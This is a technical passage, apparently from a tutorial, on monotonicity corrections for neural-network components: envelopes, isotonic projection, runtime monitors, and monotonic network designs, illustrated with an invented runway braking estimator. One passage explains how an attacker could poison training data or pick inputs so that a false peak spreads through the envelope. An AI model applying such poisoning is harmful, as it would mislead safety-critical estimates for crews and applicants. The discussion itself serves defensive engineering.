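The upper envelope U(x) is the largest f(z) over all z at or below x. Each of these satisfies f(z) ≤ g(z) + ε ≤ g(x) + ε, so U(x) ≤ g(x) + ε. Also, U(x) ≥ f(x) ≥ g(x) − ε. The lower envelope L(x) is the smallest f(z) over all z at or above x. Each of these satisfies f(z) ≥ g(z) − ε ≥ g(x) − ε, so L(x) ≥ g(x) − ε. Also, L(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ g(x) + ε. Both envelopes are therefore within ε of g(x), and so is their midpoint.

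A more general inequality gives the same result. *Approximation, characterization, and continuity of multivariate monotonic regression functions* (2020) shows that if two functions differ by at most some amount everywhere, their maxima over any set differ by at most that amount, and so do their minima. The envelopes of g are g itself, so the model's envelopes are no further from g than the model is. Lin and Dunson prove the corresponding result for isotonic projection. Westling and colleagues show that projection on a grid never increases the largest error at the grid points. Between the points, their bound includes an extra term that shrinks as the grid gets finer.

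In the six-point example with the original truth, the model and the upper envelope both have a largest error of 3. The envelope's mean squared error is higher because it has large errors at three inputs, while the model has a large error at only one. A team whose requirement limits the worst error can therefore use any of the five corrections without redoing the error analysis, although for projection and rearrangement this holds only on the grid. If the requirement limits the average error instead, the team would need to redo the analysis before using either envelope.

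The next bound concerns the change from the model's output. Let M(x) be the midpoint of the envelopes. Then

M(x) − f(x) = ½[(U(x) − f(x)) − (f(x) − L(x))].

Each term in round brackets is the size of the worst violation that involves x on one side, so it is between 0 and V, the largest violation. Half their difference is therefore between −V/2 and V/2.

No monotonic correction can do better. Take the counterexample pair x, x′ with the largest violation, so that f(x) − f(x′) = V. A monotonic correction h must satisfy h(x) ≤ h(x′). The amount by which h lowers the output at x plus the amount by which it raises the output at x′ is

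(f(x) − h(x)) + (h(x′) − f(x′)) = V + h(x′) − h(x) ≥ V,

so at least one of the two changes is V/2 or more.

*Box-constrained monotone $L_\infty$-approximations to Lipschitz regularizations, with applications to robust testing* (2019) proves the result for one input and extends it to outputs that must stay between fixed limits A and B, such as a probability that must stay between 0.01 and 0.99. The component can replace any midpoint below A with A and any midpoint above B with B, and the corrected function is still the best monotonic function within those limits.

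The midpoint is the natural choice if both directions of error are equally bad and engineers want to stay close to a model they have already tested. The correction can also weight the two envelopes unequally. According to Westling and colleagues, Daouia and Park (2013) proposed weighted averages of an upper and a lower envelope in *On Projection-type Estimators of Multivariate Isotonic Functions*. If the upper envelope has weight w and the lower one 1 − w, the correction can raise an output by at most wV and lower it by at most (1 − w)V. With V = 100 m and w = 0.9, it never shortens a braking distance by more than 10 m or lengthens one by more than 90 m. The weight has to be the same for inputs that are ordered in S, because a change of weight between them could make the output fall.

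### When the model never underestimates

For braking distance, the lower envelope is the better correction if the true distance is monotonic and the model is proven never to underestimate it, even though the upper envelope seems the obvious choice.

For any z at or above x, f(z) ≥ g(z) ≥ g(x). The lower envelope is the smallest of these f(z), so it is at least g(x). It is also no higher than f(x), so at every input it is at least as close to the truth as the model is.

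For example, the invented runway estimator outputs 1,200 m at wetness 2 and 1,100 m at wetness 4. If neither is an underestimate, an aircraft needs at most 1,100 m at wetness 4. It needs no more than that at wetness 2, so 1,100 m is a safe estimate there too, and the model's 1,200 m is longer than necessary.

The other corrections are also safe under this condition. Chernozhukov and colleagues call a correction order-preserving if, whenever one function is nowhere above another, the same is true after correcting both. All five corrections are order-preserving, and all five leave monotonic functions unchanged. So if the truth is nowhere above the model, it is also nowhere above the corrected model. The same reasoning, applied to L ≤ f ≤ U, shows that all these corrections lie between the two envelopes. The lower envelope is the lowest of them, so when all are safe, it has the smallest error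 at every input.

If an applicant uses Ducoffe's method to prove overestimation over the whole operational domain, the lower envelope becomes the better correction, since it shortens some estimates without taking any below the reference. The proof must cover every input at or above x, because the lower envelope can take its value from any of them.

### When overestimation is unproven

Without the proof, the lower envelope can turn a safe estimate into a dangerous one. Suppose the true distance is 1,180 m at wetness 2 and 1,220 m at wetness 4. The model estimates 1,200 m at wetness 2, which is long enough, and 1,100 m at wetness 4, which is 120 m short. The lower envelope then reduces the estimate at wetness 2 to 1,100 m, which is 80 m short.

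The upper envelope never lowers an output, so it cannot create an underestimate or enlarge one. At wetness 4 it raises the estimate to 1,200 m, which reduces the shortfall from 120 m to 20 m. The corrected value may still be too short, and where the model does not violate monotonicity, the envelope leaves the estimate unchanged, however short it is.

A penalty calculation for the six-point model shows how much this choice can matter. It assigns a penalty of 10 to each unit of underestimation and 1 to each unit of overestimation.

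| Correction | Cost if the truth is 3, 3.5, 4 | Cost if the truth is 5.5, 6, 6.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 65.5 |
| Upper envelope | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Lower envelope | 15 | 90 |
| Midpoint | 3 | 45 |
| Isotonic projection | 1.5 | 60 |
| Rearrangement | 7 | 60 |

If engineers knew the first possible truth was correct, they would choose projection, with a loss of 1.5. If they cannot rule out the second, projection may give a loss of 60, while the upper envelope gives at most 7.5. This favours the upper envelope when underestimation is penalised much more heavily than overestimation and nobody knows which of the model's outputs are wrong.

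In a middle case, the model sometimes underestimates, but a proof limits the shortfall to *a* metres. The model plus *a* never underestimates, so L(x) + *a* is safe. If *a* is 30, the component can issue 1,130 m at both wetness 2 and wetness 4. The upper envelope needs the same margin to be guaranteed safe, because it equals the model at the lowest wetness, where the model may be 30 m short. With the margin, it would issue 1,230 m.

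The lower envelope with a margin gives shorter distances but relies more on the proof. If the proof has missed a bad output at a high wetness, the lower envelope may apply it to many drier runways. The upper envelope cannot do this. Issuing the upper envelope may therefore be reasonable even with a proof, if the extra distance is acceptable and some doubt remains about the proof's assumptions, such as the truth being monotonic.

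Engineers may have statistical evidence instead of a proof, such as an upper confidence curve that lies above the whole true function with 95% probability. Chernozhukov and colleagues show that an order-preserving correction of a confidence band keeps at least its original probability of covering a monotonic true function. By the same argument, the lower envelope of the upper confidence curve lies above a monotonic true function with at least 95% probability. However, the 95% must apply to the whole curve at once. If each point separately has a 95% chance of being high enough, some points will probably be too low, and the lower envelope will tend to use them because it takes the smallest value.

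For some quantities, overestimation is the dangerous error. A bearing may fail in service, for example, if a component overestimates its remaining life. The choice of envelope is then reversed. Without a proof that the model never overestimates, the lower envelope is the cautious correction because it never raises an estimate. If there is such a proof, the upper envelope never overestimates either, and it gives the longest life that the model's outputs justify.

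### How one bad output spreads

An output that is too high at a low input can raise the upper envelope at many higher inputs. Suppose a model matches the original true values except at input 1, where it outputs 7.5 instead of 2.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 7 | 8 | |
| Model | 7.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 5.04 |
| Upper envelope | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 8 | 13.17 |
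| Lower envelope | 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 0.17 |
| Midpoint | 5.25 | 5.25 | 5.5 | 5.75 | 7.25 | 8 | 3.79 |
| Isotonic projection | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 7 | 8 | 1.63 |
| Rearrangement | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 7 | 7.5 | 8 | 1.79 |

The upper envelope turns one wrong output into five. None of its errors exceeds the model's own worst error of 5.5, as the bound requires, but the bound doesn't limit how many inputs are affected. The lower envelope removes almost all of the error in this example, but it is vulnerable to wrongly low outputs at high inputs.

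A false peak that covers a thousandth of the range raises the upper envelope as much as a wide one of the same height. Projection is less sensitive to narrow peaks, because they carry little weight in an average. A peak in the middle of the range can raise outputs over the upper half of the domain if S has one input, and over a quarter if it has two. Inputs outside S limit how far the error spreads, because the envelope compares only cases in which those inputs are equal. For example, if weight is outside S and the peak occurs only near 60 tonnes, estimates at 70 tonnes don't change.

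An attacker who can influence the training data could exploit this by planting a false high output at inputs that few tests cover, such as a dry runway with an unusual combination of weight and speed. The component's estimates for wetter runways would then be too long, but tests of the model alone might find nothing because the model's own outputs for those runways could still be correct. An exact solver makes the attack more effective because it is certain to find the false peak.

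An attacker who controls only the inputs may benefit too. For example, suppose a loan score must not fall as income rises, and applicants can choose how to word the loan's purpose, which is outside S. An applicant discovers that a certain wording makes the model give a falsely high score at one very low income. Without the envelope, only applicants with about that income could exploit this error, but the upper envelope extends it to anyone with a higher income.

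For braking distance, a planted high output reduces availability, since crews may turn away from runways that are long enough. With the lower envelope, a planted low output on a flooded runway could shorten the estimates for all drier runways, which is a safety hazard. A proof that the model never underestimates braking distance rules this out, if it covers the exact model on board.

Engineers can use a ceiling from another source to limit how far false high outputs spread. If c is a monotonic function that the true value never exceeds, the smaller of U(x) and c(x) is also monotonic and creates no new underestimates. If c(x) = x + 3 is a valid ceiling in the last example, the component issues 4, 5, 6, 7, 7.5 and 8 for inputs 1 to 6. Without the ceiling, it issues 7.5 for the first five inputs and 8 for the sixth.

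### Published results on accuracy

Chernozhukov and colleagues tested rearrangement and projection on simulated data resembling children's height charts. They fitted curves by four methods, none of which guarantees that height rises with age, and measured how far each curve was from the known true curve before and after correction. The table gives the root mean squared error after correction as a share of the error before it.

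| Original curve | Rearranged | Isotonic | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Local linear | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Regression splines | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Fourier series | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

The Fourier curve had by far the largest error before correction, because it fits waves to a relationship that has none. Correction removed more than half of the error in this curve, but only 1% to 7% of the error in the others. The benefit therefore depended much more on the quality of the original model than on which of these corrections was used.

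Lin and Dunson report a similar pattern for six simulated curves with 100 noisy observations each. Their method projects many plausible curves drawn from a statistical model rather than one fitted curve. Projection reduced the error by 25% for the flat curve (from 0.151 to 0.113) and by 2% to 12% for the other five.

The effect almost disappears with larger data sets and models that already predict well, as in COMET's tests of envelopes. Bonakdarpour and colleagues corrected random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, on four data sets. The error for house prices was 2.594% before and after correction, and accuracy for income level changed from 87.0% to 87.1%. For diabetes progression, mean squared error changed from 3,209 to 3,210, with a standard error of nearly 400. These results suggest that correction does little harm to average accuracy, but they provide little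 evidence about the few inputs where a correction is large.

Results on small data sets are less favourable. In *Compensating data shortages in manufacturing with monotonicity knowledge*, von Kurnatowski, Schmid and colleagues (2020) corrected models of two industrial processes by projection and by rearrangement, and neither method was consistently better. With one input, projection had the lower root mean squared error for the angle of bent glass (1.38° against 1.84°), while rearrangement had a slightly lower error for the hardness of pressed steel (4.83 against 5.09 on the Vickers scale). The researchers measured these errors on the five or six data points used for training, so the differences are weak evidence about new inputs.

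Von Kurnatowski and colleagues' steel model with four inputs also shows that projection can spread an error. The hardness of the part should fall as the robot takes longer to move the hot metal to the press. At low furnace temperatures, the original model's predicted hardness fell to a false minimum at about 2.5 seconds of extra handling time and then rose again. Projection removed the rise but left predictions unnecessarily low from about 1.5 seconds onwards. They also object to the kinks that projection produces, which they consider almost always unphysical. Their projected glass-bending model has plateaus as well. Envelopes have them too, which could matter if the next system uses the slope of the output as well as its value.

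They left rearrangement out of the tests with several inputs because the version they considered isn't guaranteed to be monotonic on small data sets. This doesn't contradict the proof by Chernozhukov and colleagues, which covers direct sorting. Their paper mentions a related smoothed method that had been shown to be monotonic only for large samples, and this is probably the version left out of the tests. An engineer using a rearrangement package should check which of the two methods it implements.

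A correction can also damage a property unrelated to accuracy. Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, consider an admissions score that should not fall as a student's poverty level rises, other things being equal. Ideally, group averages should not favour the richer group either. Projection cannot worsen the average gap between neighbouring poverty levels, but they construct an example in which it worsens the largest gap.

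In the example, projection raises the score of students who failed the bar exam from 1.0 to 1.5 at one poverty level, and from 0.5 to 1.5 at the next, poorer level. Each failing student at the poorer level gains more, but 90% of students at the richer level failed, compared with 10% at the poorer level, so the richer group's average rises by 0.45 and the poorer group's by only 0.1. The gap in favour of the richer group grows from 0.85 to 1.2, although every individual comparison is now in the right order. If a component must also meet a requirement on group averages, engineers need to test that requirement on the corrected outputs, even if the model alone has passed.

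## Running the envelope as a monitor

A corrected component issues the envelope's value. A monitor uses the gap between that value and the model's output, which is U(x) − f(x) for the upper envelope and f(x) − L(x) for the lower one. The gap is never negative, and any gap above zero is an alarm. The six-point model has these gaps:

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model output | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
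| Gap to the upper envelope | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Gap to the lower envelope | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The upper envelope flags inputs 3 and 4, and the lower envelope flags input 2, but both detect the same conflict, and neither shows which output is wrong. If the true values at inputs 2, 3 and 4 are 3, 3.5 and 4, the large error is at input 2, and a monitor using the upper envelope passes that output while flagging two that are nearly right. If the true values are 5.5, 6 and 6.5, the same monitor is right to flag the outputs at inputs 3 and 4.

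An alarm does prove that the model is wrong somewhere, provided that the true function g is monotonic. Let z be the input that determines the upper envelope at x. Then

(f(z) − g(z)) + (g(x) − f(x)) = gap + g(x) − g(z) ≥ gap,

so the model is too high at z or too low at x by at least half the gap. In the six-point model, the alarm at input 4 means an error of at least 1.5 at input 2 or input 4. A monitor that computes both envelopes flags every input that belongs to a counterexample pair, but it needs two searches per prediction.

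### Four responses to an alarm

At wetness 4, the invented runway estimator outputs 1,100 m and its upper envelope is 1,200 m. The component can respond in four ways.

| Response | Issued at wetness 4 | Are the issued outputs monotonic? |
|---|---|---|
| Log only | 1,100 m | No |
| Correct silently | 1,200 m | Yes |
| Correct and warn | 1,200 m and a warning | Yes |
| Switch to a backup function | The backup's value | Not in general |

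Logging alone is runtime verification, in which a monitor flags violations but never changes the system's behaviour. Cassar (2018), in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*, contrasts this with runtime enforcement, in which the monitor sits between the system and its surroundings and corrects violations before they reach those surroundings. Issuing the envelope's value is enforcement, with or without a warning. Runtime adaptation falls between the two, since the monitor may let a violation through and then act to limit the damage or prevent a repeat. An example is a component that issues the 1,100 m and hands over to another function from the next prediction onwards.

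Cassar says an enforcer should be sound, meaning that the requirement always holds after the enforcer acts, and transparent, meaning that it doesn't change a system that already meets the requirement. The exact envelope is both, because it is always monotonic and equals the model whenever the model is monotonic. Interval bounds are sound but not transparent, because they can raise the outputs of a model that is already monotonic.

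Switching to a backup is the usual response in run-time assurance, for which the industry standard ASTM F3269-21 sets out an architecture. In *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*, Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues apply this architecture, without the backup function, to a system that warns of nearby aircraft and proposes avoiding manoeuvres. When the monitor cannot validate the data, it restricts the system's output, for example by suppressing warnings or allowing only vertical manoeuvres. A braking component could similarly withhold its estimate and leave the crew to use printed tables.

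An envelope fits this architecture awkwardly because its corrected value comes from the same model that the monitor is checking. The correction restores the order but adds no independent knowledge of the true distance. An independent backup can add that knowledge, but using it only for flagged inputs can disturb the order. For example, if the backup gives a fixed 2,000 m at wetness 4 and the model then gives 1,250 m at wetness 5, the estimate falls as wetness rises. If the component stays with the backup for the rest of the landing, the remaining estimates are in order with each other but may still conflict with earlier ones.

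Responses can also depend on how serious the alarm is. In a taxiing demonstration by Collins Aerospace, a network estimated the position of the taxiway's centre line from camera images, and monitors could order the aircraft to slow down or halt. Cofer (2020) explains in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* that slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway. The braking component could log gaps below 5 m and warn the crew about gaps above 50 m, while correcting the output in both cases.

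Designers often make a monitor wait until a fault has persisted for some time, to avoid nuisance trips. Torens and colleagues mention a recommended practice for aircraft monitors that covers nuisance trips and confirmation times. An envelope can reasonably delay the warning or the switch, but not the correction, because the component would issue outputs in the wrong order while the monitor waited.

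### Why a tolerance breaks the order

Engineers may want to leave small gaps uncorrected. Suppose the runway component issues the model's output when the gap is at most 60 m and the upper envelope otherwise. At wetness 2, 3 and 4 it issues 1,200, 1,150 and 1,200 m. The gap at wetness 3 is 50 m, so the component issues the model's output there, and the issued distance falls from wetness 2 to 3 even though the runway is getting wetter. Just above wetness 3.2, where the gap passes 60 m, the issued distance jumps from 1,140 to 1,200 m.

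If the tolerance is τ, the issued value is never above the upper envelope and never more than τ below it. The output can therefore fall by at most τ, as with a solver that is off by a known amount. This may satisfy a requirement that allows a drop of τ, but not one that demands exact monotonicity.

On a grid of inputs, engineers can restore exact order by adding a slope. Gergatsouli and colleagues subtract an amount that shrinks with each step up the grid. For braking distance, the cautious equivalent is to add τ for each step. With τ = 60 m and wetness in whole numbers, the component would add 120 m at wetness 2 and 180 m at wetness 3, and output 1,320 and 1,330 m. But it would also add 360 m at wetness 6, although the full correction never exceeds 100 m. The method makes more sense for rounding errors, since a possible drop of 0.001 m on a grid of 1,000 steps adds at most 1 m.

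The simplest arrangement is to apply the tolerance only to the warning and issue the envelope's value every time.

### A monitor that remembers its outputs

A cheaper monitor doesn't compute the envelope at all. It stores every input it has received and the value it issued there. For a new input x, it finds two limits:

- lo, the highest value already issued at any stored input at or below x
- hi, the lowest value already issued at any stored input at or above x

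If no stored input provides a lower or upper limit, that side stays open. The monitor returns the model's output if it lies between lo and hi, and otherwise returns the nearer limit. Gergatsouli and colleagues use the same rule in their one-input method and write it as the median of f(x), lo and hi. Each prediction requires one evaluation of the network and some comparisons.

The method requires lo ≤ hi, which always holds. Suppose the stored values are in order so far, as they trivially are at the start. Let a be the stored input that provides lo, and b the one that provides hi. Since a ≤ x ≤ b, their issued values are in order, so lo ≤ hi. The new value lies between these limits, so it is at least as high as every value issued below x and no higher than any value issued above x. The stored values therefore remain in order, and the same argument applies to the next input. If x has come up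 before, its stored value is both lo and hi, so the monitor repeats its earlier answer.

The result depends on the order of the queries, as two inputs of the six-point model show.

| Queries | First value issued | Limit on the second | Model's second output | Second value issued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 2, then input 4 | 6 | At least 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Input 4, then input 2 | 3 | At most 3 | 6 | 3 |

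Both results are monotonic, but if the outputs are braking distances, the second sequence halves the estimated distance at input 2 because of an earlier query about a different input. The monitor cannot avoid this by only raising outputs, because once it has issued 3 at input 4, any value above 3 at input 2 would violate monotonicity.

The issued value always stays between the lower and upper envelopes. Gergatsouli and colleagues prove that it never exceeds the upper envelope for models with one input, and the same reasoning works for the lower envelope and for several inputs. So if the true function is monotonic and the model is within ε of it everywhere, the issued values are too.

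The stored history can also be of little use, because the limits come only from stored inputs that match x in everything outside S. If the component receives aircraft weight to the nearest kilogram, two landings will rarely match, so the monitor will usually find no limits and pass the output unchanged. The outputs it has issued respect the required order, but only because hardly any of them are comparable. Rounding the weight to the nearest tonne before it reaches the network creates more matches but loses some accuracy. An envelope doesn't need past matches because it searches inputs that nobody has queried.

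As with Ailon and colleagues' filter, erasing the history removes the guarantee, and two computers with separate histories can issue conflicting values. One solution is to fix the order of inputs in advance. If that order puts input 4 before input 2, a component that receives input 2 first works out what it would issue at input 4, then applies the limit that value sets. The issued value depends only on the input, so the component needs no memory.

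The number of evaluations an order-independent method needs must grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Awasthi, Jha and colleagues (2014) prove this for two-valued inputs in *Limitations of Local Filters of Lipschitz and Monotone Functions*, even if the method can choose each evaluation based on earlier ones and may change a monotonic function by a fixed amount. But their lower bound for d inputs is 2^(0.009d), which is only about 500 at d = 1,000, so it is also too weak to be informative for a component with 15 inputs.

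### What to log

For each alarm, the component should record the input, the model's output, the gap, the conflicting input and the solver's time. Sivaraman and colleagues call the conflicting input the envelope counterexample, and a solver returns it along with the maximum. Many alarms can have one cause. In the six-point model, the alarms at inputs 3 and 4 both lead back to input 2, so an engineer can start there.

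For a surrogate such as the braking network, engineers can then run the slow reference model on the ground at both inputs of the pair to find out which output was wrong, since the alarm alone doesn't show this. They can also use the solver's time to notice early that a search is getting close to its deadline.

The alarm rate can rise without the model getting worse. A trained model doesn't change in operation unless someone updates it, so the gap at each input is fixed. The runway estimator's upper envelope differs from the model between wetness 2 and about 4.7. If 10% of summer landings and 30% of winter landings fall in that range, the alarm rate triples in winter. To find out what has changed, engineers can run the logged inputs through a reference copy of the component. If the gaps are the same, the mix of inputs has changed or a sensor is faulty. If they differ, the cause is in the deployed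 component, such as a wrong software version.

Small counts also fluctuate. A rise from 20 alarms in 1,000 landings to 30 in the next 1,000 could easily be chance, because the difference has a standard error of about 7.

Engineers can also use recorded data to estimate reliability, the probability that a system will run without failure over, for example, the next hour. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* recommends this because checks before deployment cannot anticipate every condition. Engineers need the true values for a sample of both flagged and unflagged outputs, not just a count of alarms, because a flagged output may be right and an unflagged one wrong.

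### Testing with planted violations

If a monitor never raises an alarm, the model may be monotonic or the monitor may be broken. Engineers can distinguish these cases by planting a violation whose size they know. In the runway estimator, the weight of the second neuron controls the dip:

| Weight of the second neuron | Model output at wetness 4 | Gap the monitor should report |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | 1,200 m | 0 m |
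| −101 | 1,198 m | 2 m |
| −200 | 1,000 m | 200 m |

The first version is monotonic and tests for false alarms. The second tests whether the monitor detects a small violation, and the third whether it measures a large one correctly. Other tests should target likely mistakes in the search. A narrow peak between two grid points will expose a grid that is too coarse. A peak at a point lower than x in two inputs at once will expose a program that searches each input separately. A peak at a different aircraft weight should cause no alarm if weight is outside S.

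When violations are planted, the correct monitor response is known, but the violations are artificial. Collins tested its taxiing monitors on more natural errors by deliberately using badly trained networks. Cofer shows a network trained only on morning images steering an aircraft at four in the afternoon, where a monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe.

If the monitor can change what happens next, testing its effect requires a controlled comparison. For instance, an early warning might lead a crew to abandon a landing, so the inputs that would have caused a later alarm would never occur. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) made this comparison in a driving simulator by recording each trip without the monitor and then replaying the same actions with it. They let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before a recorded crash,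 so an earlier false alarm could not prevent the dangerous situation.

### Errors that cause no alarm

An estimator whose outputs are 300 m too short at every wetness can still be monotonic, in which case its envelopes equal its outputs and the gap is always zero. The monitor also doesn't detect faulty inputs. If a sensor reads wetness 0 on a flooded runway, the runway component issues 1,000 m instead of 1,400 m without an alarm, because 1,000 m is the right output for wetness 0.

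Other monitors can cover some of these errors. Cofer lists four things to watch: a learned component's inputs, its internal state, its outputs and the state of the whole system. An envelope covers only the outputs. To detect faulty inputs, the system usually needs a second source of information. Torens and colleagues describe an aircraft-warning system that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast, which can be wrong or forged. Its monitor compares them with readings from the aircraft's own surveillance sensor at least every ten seconds, and requires the two altitudes to agree to within 200 feet. A braking component would need a similar check on its wetness reading.

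### When a better model makes the monitor less useful

Retraining a model can change the kinds of errors it makes, and the monitor may be worse at catching the new ones. Terrosi and colleagues observed this in their simulated car. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning drove the car, and a separate monitor, which used no machine learning, applied the brakes if a laser sensor detected an imminent collision. They saved the network at five stages of training and tested each version on 150 trips, each run at four traffic levels with four random seeds, for a total of 2,400 scenarios per version. They defined the monitor's coverage as the share of the network's crashes that it prevented.

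The second and fifth versions were the safest drivers without the monitor. The table compares them in two of the four traffic levels.

| | Version 2 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal traffic** | | |
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Coverage | 76% | 57% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| **Twice as many vehicles** | | |
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
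| Coverage | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.173 | 0.204 |

Version 5 drove better than version 2 in both conditions, but the car as a whole crashed more often with version 5, by 18% in the heavier traffic. The same reversal occurred at the other two traffic levels. More training had removed many of the crashes that the monitor could have prevented, and the remaining ones were harder for it to prevent. Combining version 5's own crash rate with the monitor's coverage measured for version 2 would have underestimated the car's average crash rate by 39%.

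These figures come from a car that crashed every few kilometres, and Terrosi and colleagues do not expect them to apply to real vehicles. They present the result as proof that the effect can occur, not as evidence of how common it is. The test also left out crashes that a monitor might cause, such as a rear-end collision when the car brakes for a false alarm.

Retraining cannot weaken an envelope's guarantee of monotonicity, provided engineers recompute any stored bounds for the new model. But it could affect dangerous errors much as it did in the simulated car. In an invented example, a model gives dangerously short distances on 100 of 10,000 landings, and the envelope raises 70 of them to a safe value. After retraining, the model gives only 50 dangerously short distances, but most of them do not violate monotonicity, so the envelope corrects just 10. The model makes half as many dangerous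 errors, but the component as a whole issues 40 instead of 30.

This could be a particular risk if training targets the violations the monitor detects. Terrosi and colleagues leave a similar question for future work, asking whether training the driver on the monitor's alerts would reduce coverage further. After each retraining, engineers should therefore measure the whole component's errors against the reference model rather than assume the envelope still corrects the same share of them.

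## Comparing the envelope with models built or trained to be monotonic

An envelope makes a component monotonic without changing the model inside it. Engineers who are free to change the model can instead choose a design that can only represent monotonic functions, train an ordinary network so that it violates monotonicity less often, or keep retraining a network until a solver certifies that it is monotonic.

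### Sign-constrained weights

The oldest approach is to keep every weight non-negative. Each neuron then adds up non-negative multiples of its inputs and applies ReLU, which never falls as its input rises, so the whole network preserves order. First-layer weights on inputs outside S can have any sign, but all later weights must be non-negative.

Requiring non-negative weights is too restrictive with ReLU. Suppose braking distance rises by 100 m per unit of wetness up to a wetness of 3 and then levels off. A ReLU network with non-negative weights cannot represent this, because each neuron that switches on adds to the slope and none can reduce it. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, explain that such networks can only represent convex functions, whose slope never decreases. Older designs avoided the problem with S-shaped activations that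 flatten out at both ends, but these give the output a fixed ceiling and slow training wherever the curve is nearly flat.

Making the weights negative instead solves the problem. Two negative weights in a row preserve the order, because the second reverses the reversal made by the first. For example,

1300 − 100·ReLU(3 − x)

is 1,000 m at wetness 0, rises to 1,300 m at wetness 3 and stays there. Wetness has a weight of −1 and the neuron's output a weight of −100. Sartor and colleagues prove that a network with four layers of non-positive weights and ReLU can approximate any monotonic function.

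Such a network can still be hard to train. If the inputs are positive and the constants start at zero, every neuron in the first layer outputs zero, and the gradient for that layer's weights is zero too. Sartor and colleagues therefore let the weights take either sign and choose the activation according to the sign. A positive weight w contributes w·ReLU(x). A negative weight contributes w·ReLU(−x), which also rises with x, because ReLU(−x) falls as x rises and multiplying by a negative weight reverses the direction. The layer is monotonic whatever weights training produces, and Sartor and colleagues observed no extra running time in the networks they tested.

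All these designs assume that a worse condition means a larger input, which is not true of the ten brake inputs in the Airbus network. Engineers could replace these inputs with four counts for each side of the aircraft: the brakes in altered mode or worse, in emergency mode or worse, in burst mode or worse, and released. One brake state is at least as bad as another in the expert's ranking exactly when all eight counts are at least as high. Pre-processing can calculate the counts from the existing inputs, but engineers would have to retrain the network to use them.

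### Min-max networks and lattices

A min-max network, a design from the 1990s, calculates several linear functions with non-negative weights, sorts them into groups, takes the largest value in each group and outputs the smallest of those. Maxima and minima of rising functions also rise, so the output is monotonic. The upper envelope of the invented runway estimator can be written in this form:

U(x) = min(1000 + 100x, max(1200, 500 + 150x))

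The first function gives the rise up to wetness 2, the constant gives the flat stretch, and the last gives the final rise. Finding such functions by training is harder. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* says that min-max networks do not work well in practice. One likely reason is that each output comes from a single linear function, so each training example adjusts only that function. A 2024 version replaces the maxima and minima with smooth approximations.

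A lattice stores output values at the points of a grid and interpolates between them. It is monotonic if the stored values never decrease from one grid point to the next as any input increases. Size is a problem because 13 inputs with three grid values each need 3¹³ = 1,594,323 stored values. Deep lattice networks, introduced in 2017, combine many small lattices in layers.

*An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (Henry, Dogga and colleagues, 2026) splits a 13-sensor problem into stages. Small rule tables estimate the health of engine components from the sensors, a fixed rule converts health into damage, and further tables convert damage into remaining life. The whole model has 411 rules. It adds up non-negative steps stored in the last tables, so the predicted life never rises when the estimated damage rises.

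This guarantee applies only from the damage estimates onward, because the tables that convert sensor readings into those estimates have no such constraint. When Henry and colleagues left all isolated fan faults out of training and tested the model on them, the damage estimate rose only part of the way as the fan failed. The predicted life was therefore too long, with a typical error of 19.6 flight cycles, compared with 10 to 13 for most other faults. Henry and colleagues designed the rules to allow formal verification but did not carry it out.

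### A bounded slope plus a linear term

*Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* (2021) starts with a network g that may rise or fall, but by no more than λ per unit of change in any one input. Training can enforce this by limiting the size of each layer's weights. The model is then

f(x) = g(x) + λ · (the sum of the inputs in S).

Suppose x lies at or below x′, and the inputs in S rise by a total of T between them. Then

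- g(x′) − g(x) ≥ −λT, because of the limit on g
- f(x′) − f(x) = g(x′) − g(x) + λT ≥ 0.

The linear term rises at least as fast as g can fall, so the slope of f in each input in S lies between 0 and 2λ. If the true distance rises by up to 150 m per unit of wetness, λ must be at least 75 for the model to match that slope. With λ = 75, the upper limit also ensures that an error of 0.1 in the wetness reading changes the estimate by at most 15 m.

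The limit on g's slope has to apply to each input separately. *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* notes that other limits make the slopes depend on each other. For instance, if the limit applied to the square root of the sum of the squared slopes, a model that was flat in one input in S would have to rise at a rate of exactly λ in every other input in S.

*Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (2023) reports that a later version adds negligible computing time and gives competitive accuracy even with very few parameters. The paper says the choice of starting weights could be improved.

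Rounding affects bounded-slope models more than it affects sign-constrained networks. Where f is flat, the fall in g cancels the rise in the linear term, so a rounding error in either can put two outputs in the wrong order. A bounded-slope model therefore needs a small tolerance in its requirement. A sign-constrained network can do without one, for the same reason that interval bounds can.

### How accurate current designs are

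In 2020, COMET had lower errors than min-max networks and deep lattice networks on both regression data sets tested. On the fuel economy data with three monotonic inputs, its mean squared error was 8.81, compared with 10.14 for the min-max network and 13.34 for the lattice network. Sivaraman and colleagues tuned both networks separately for each set of monotonic inputs, so the comparison was reasonable for its time. Newer designs have since outperformed all three methods.

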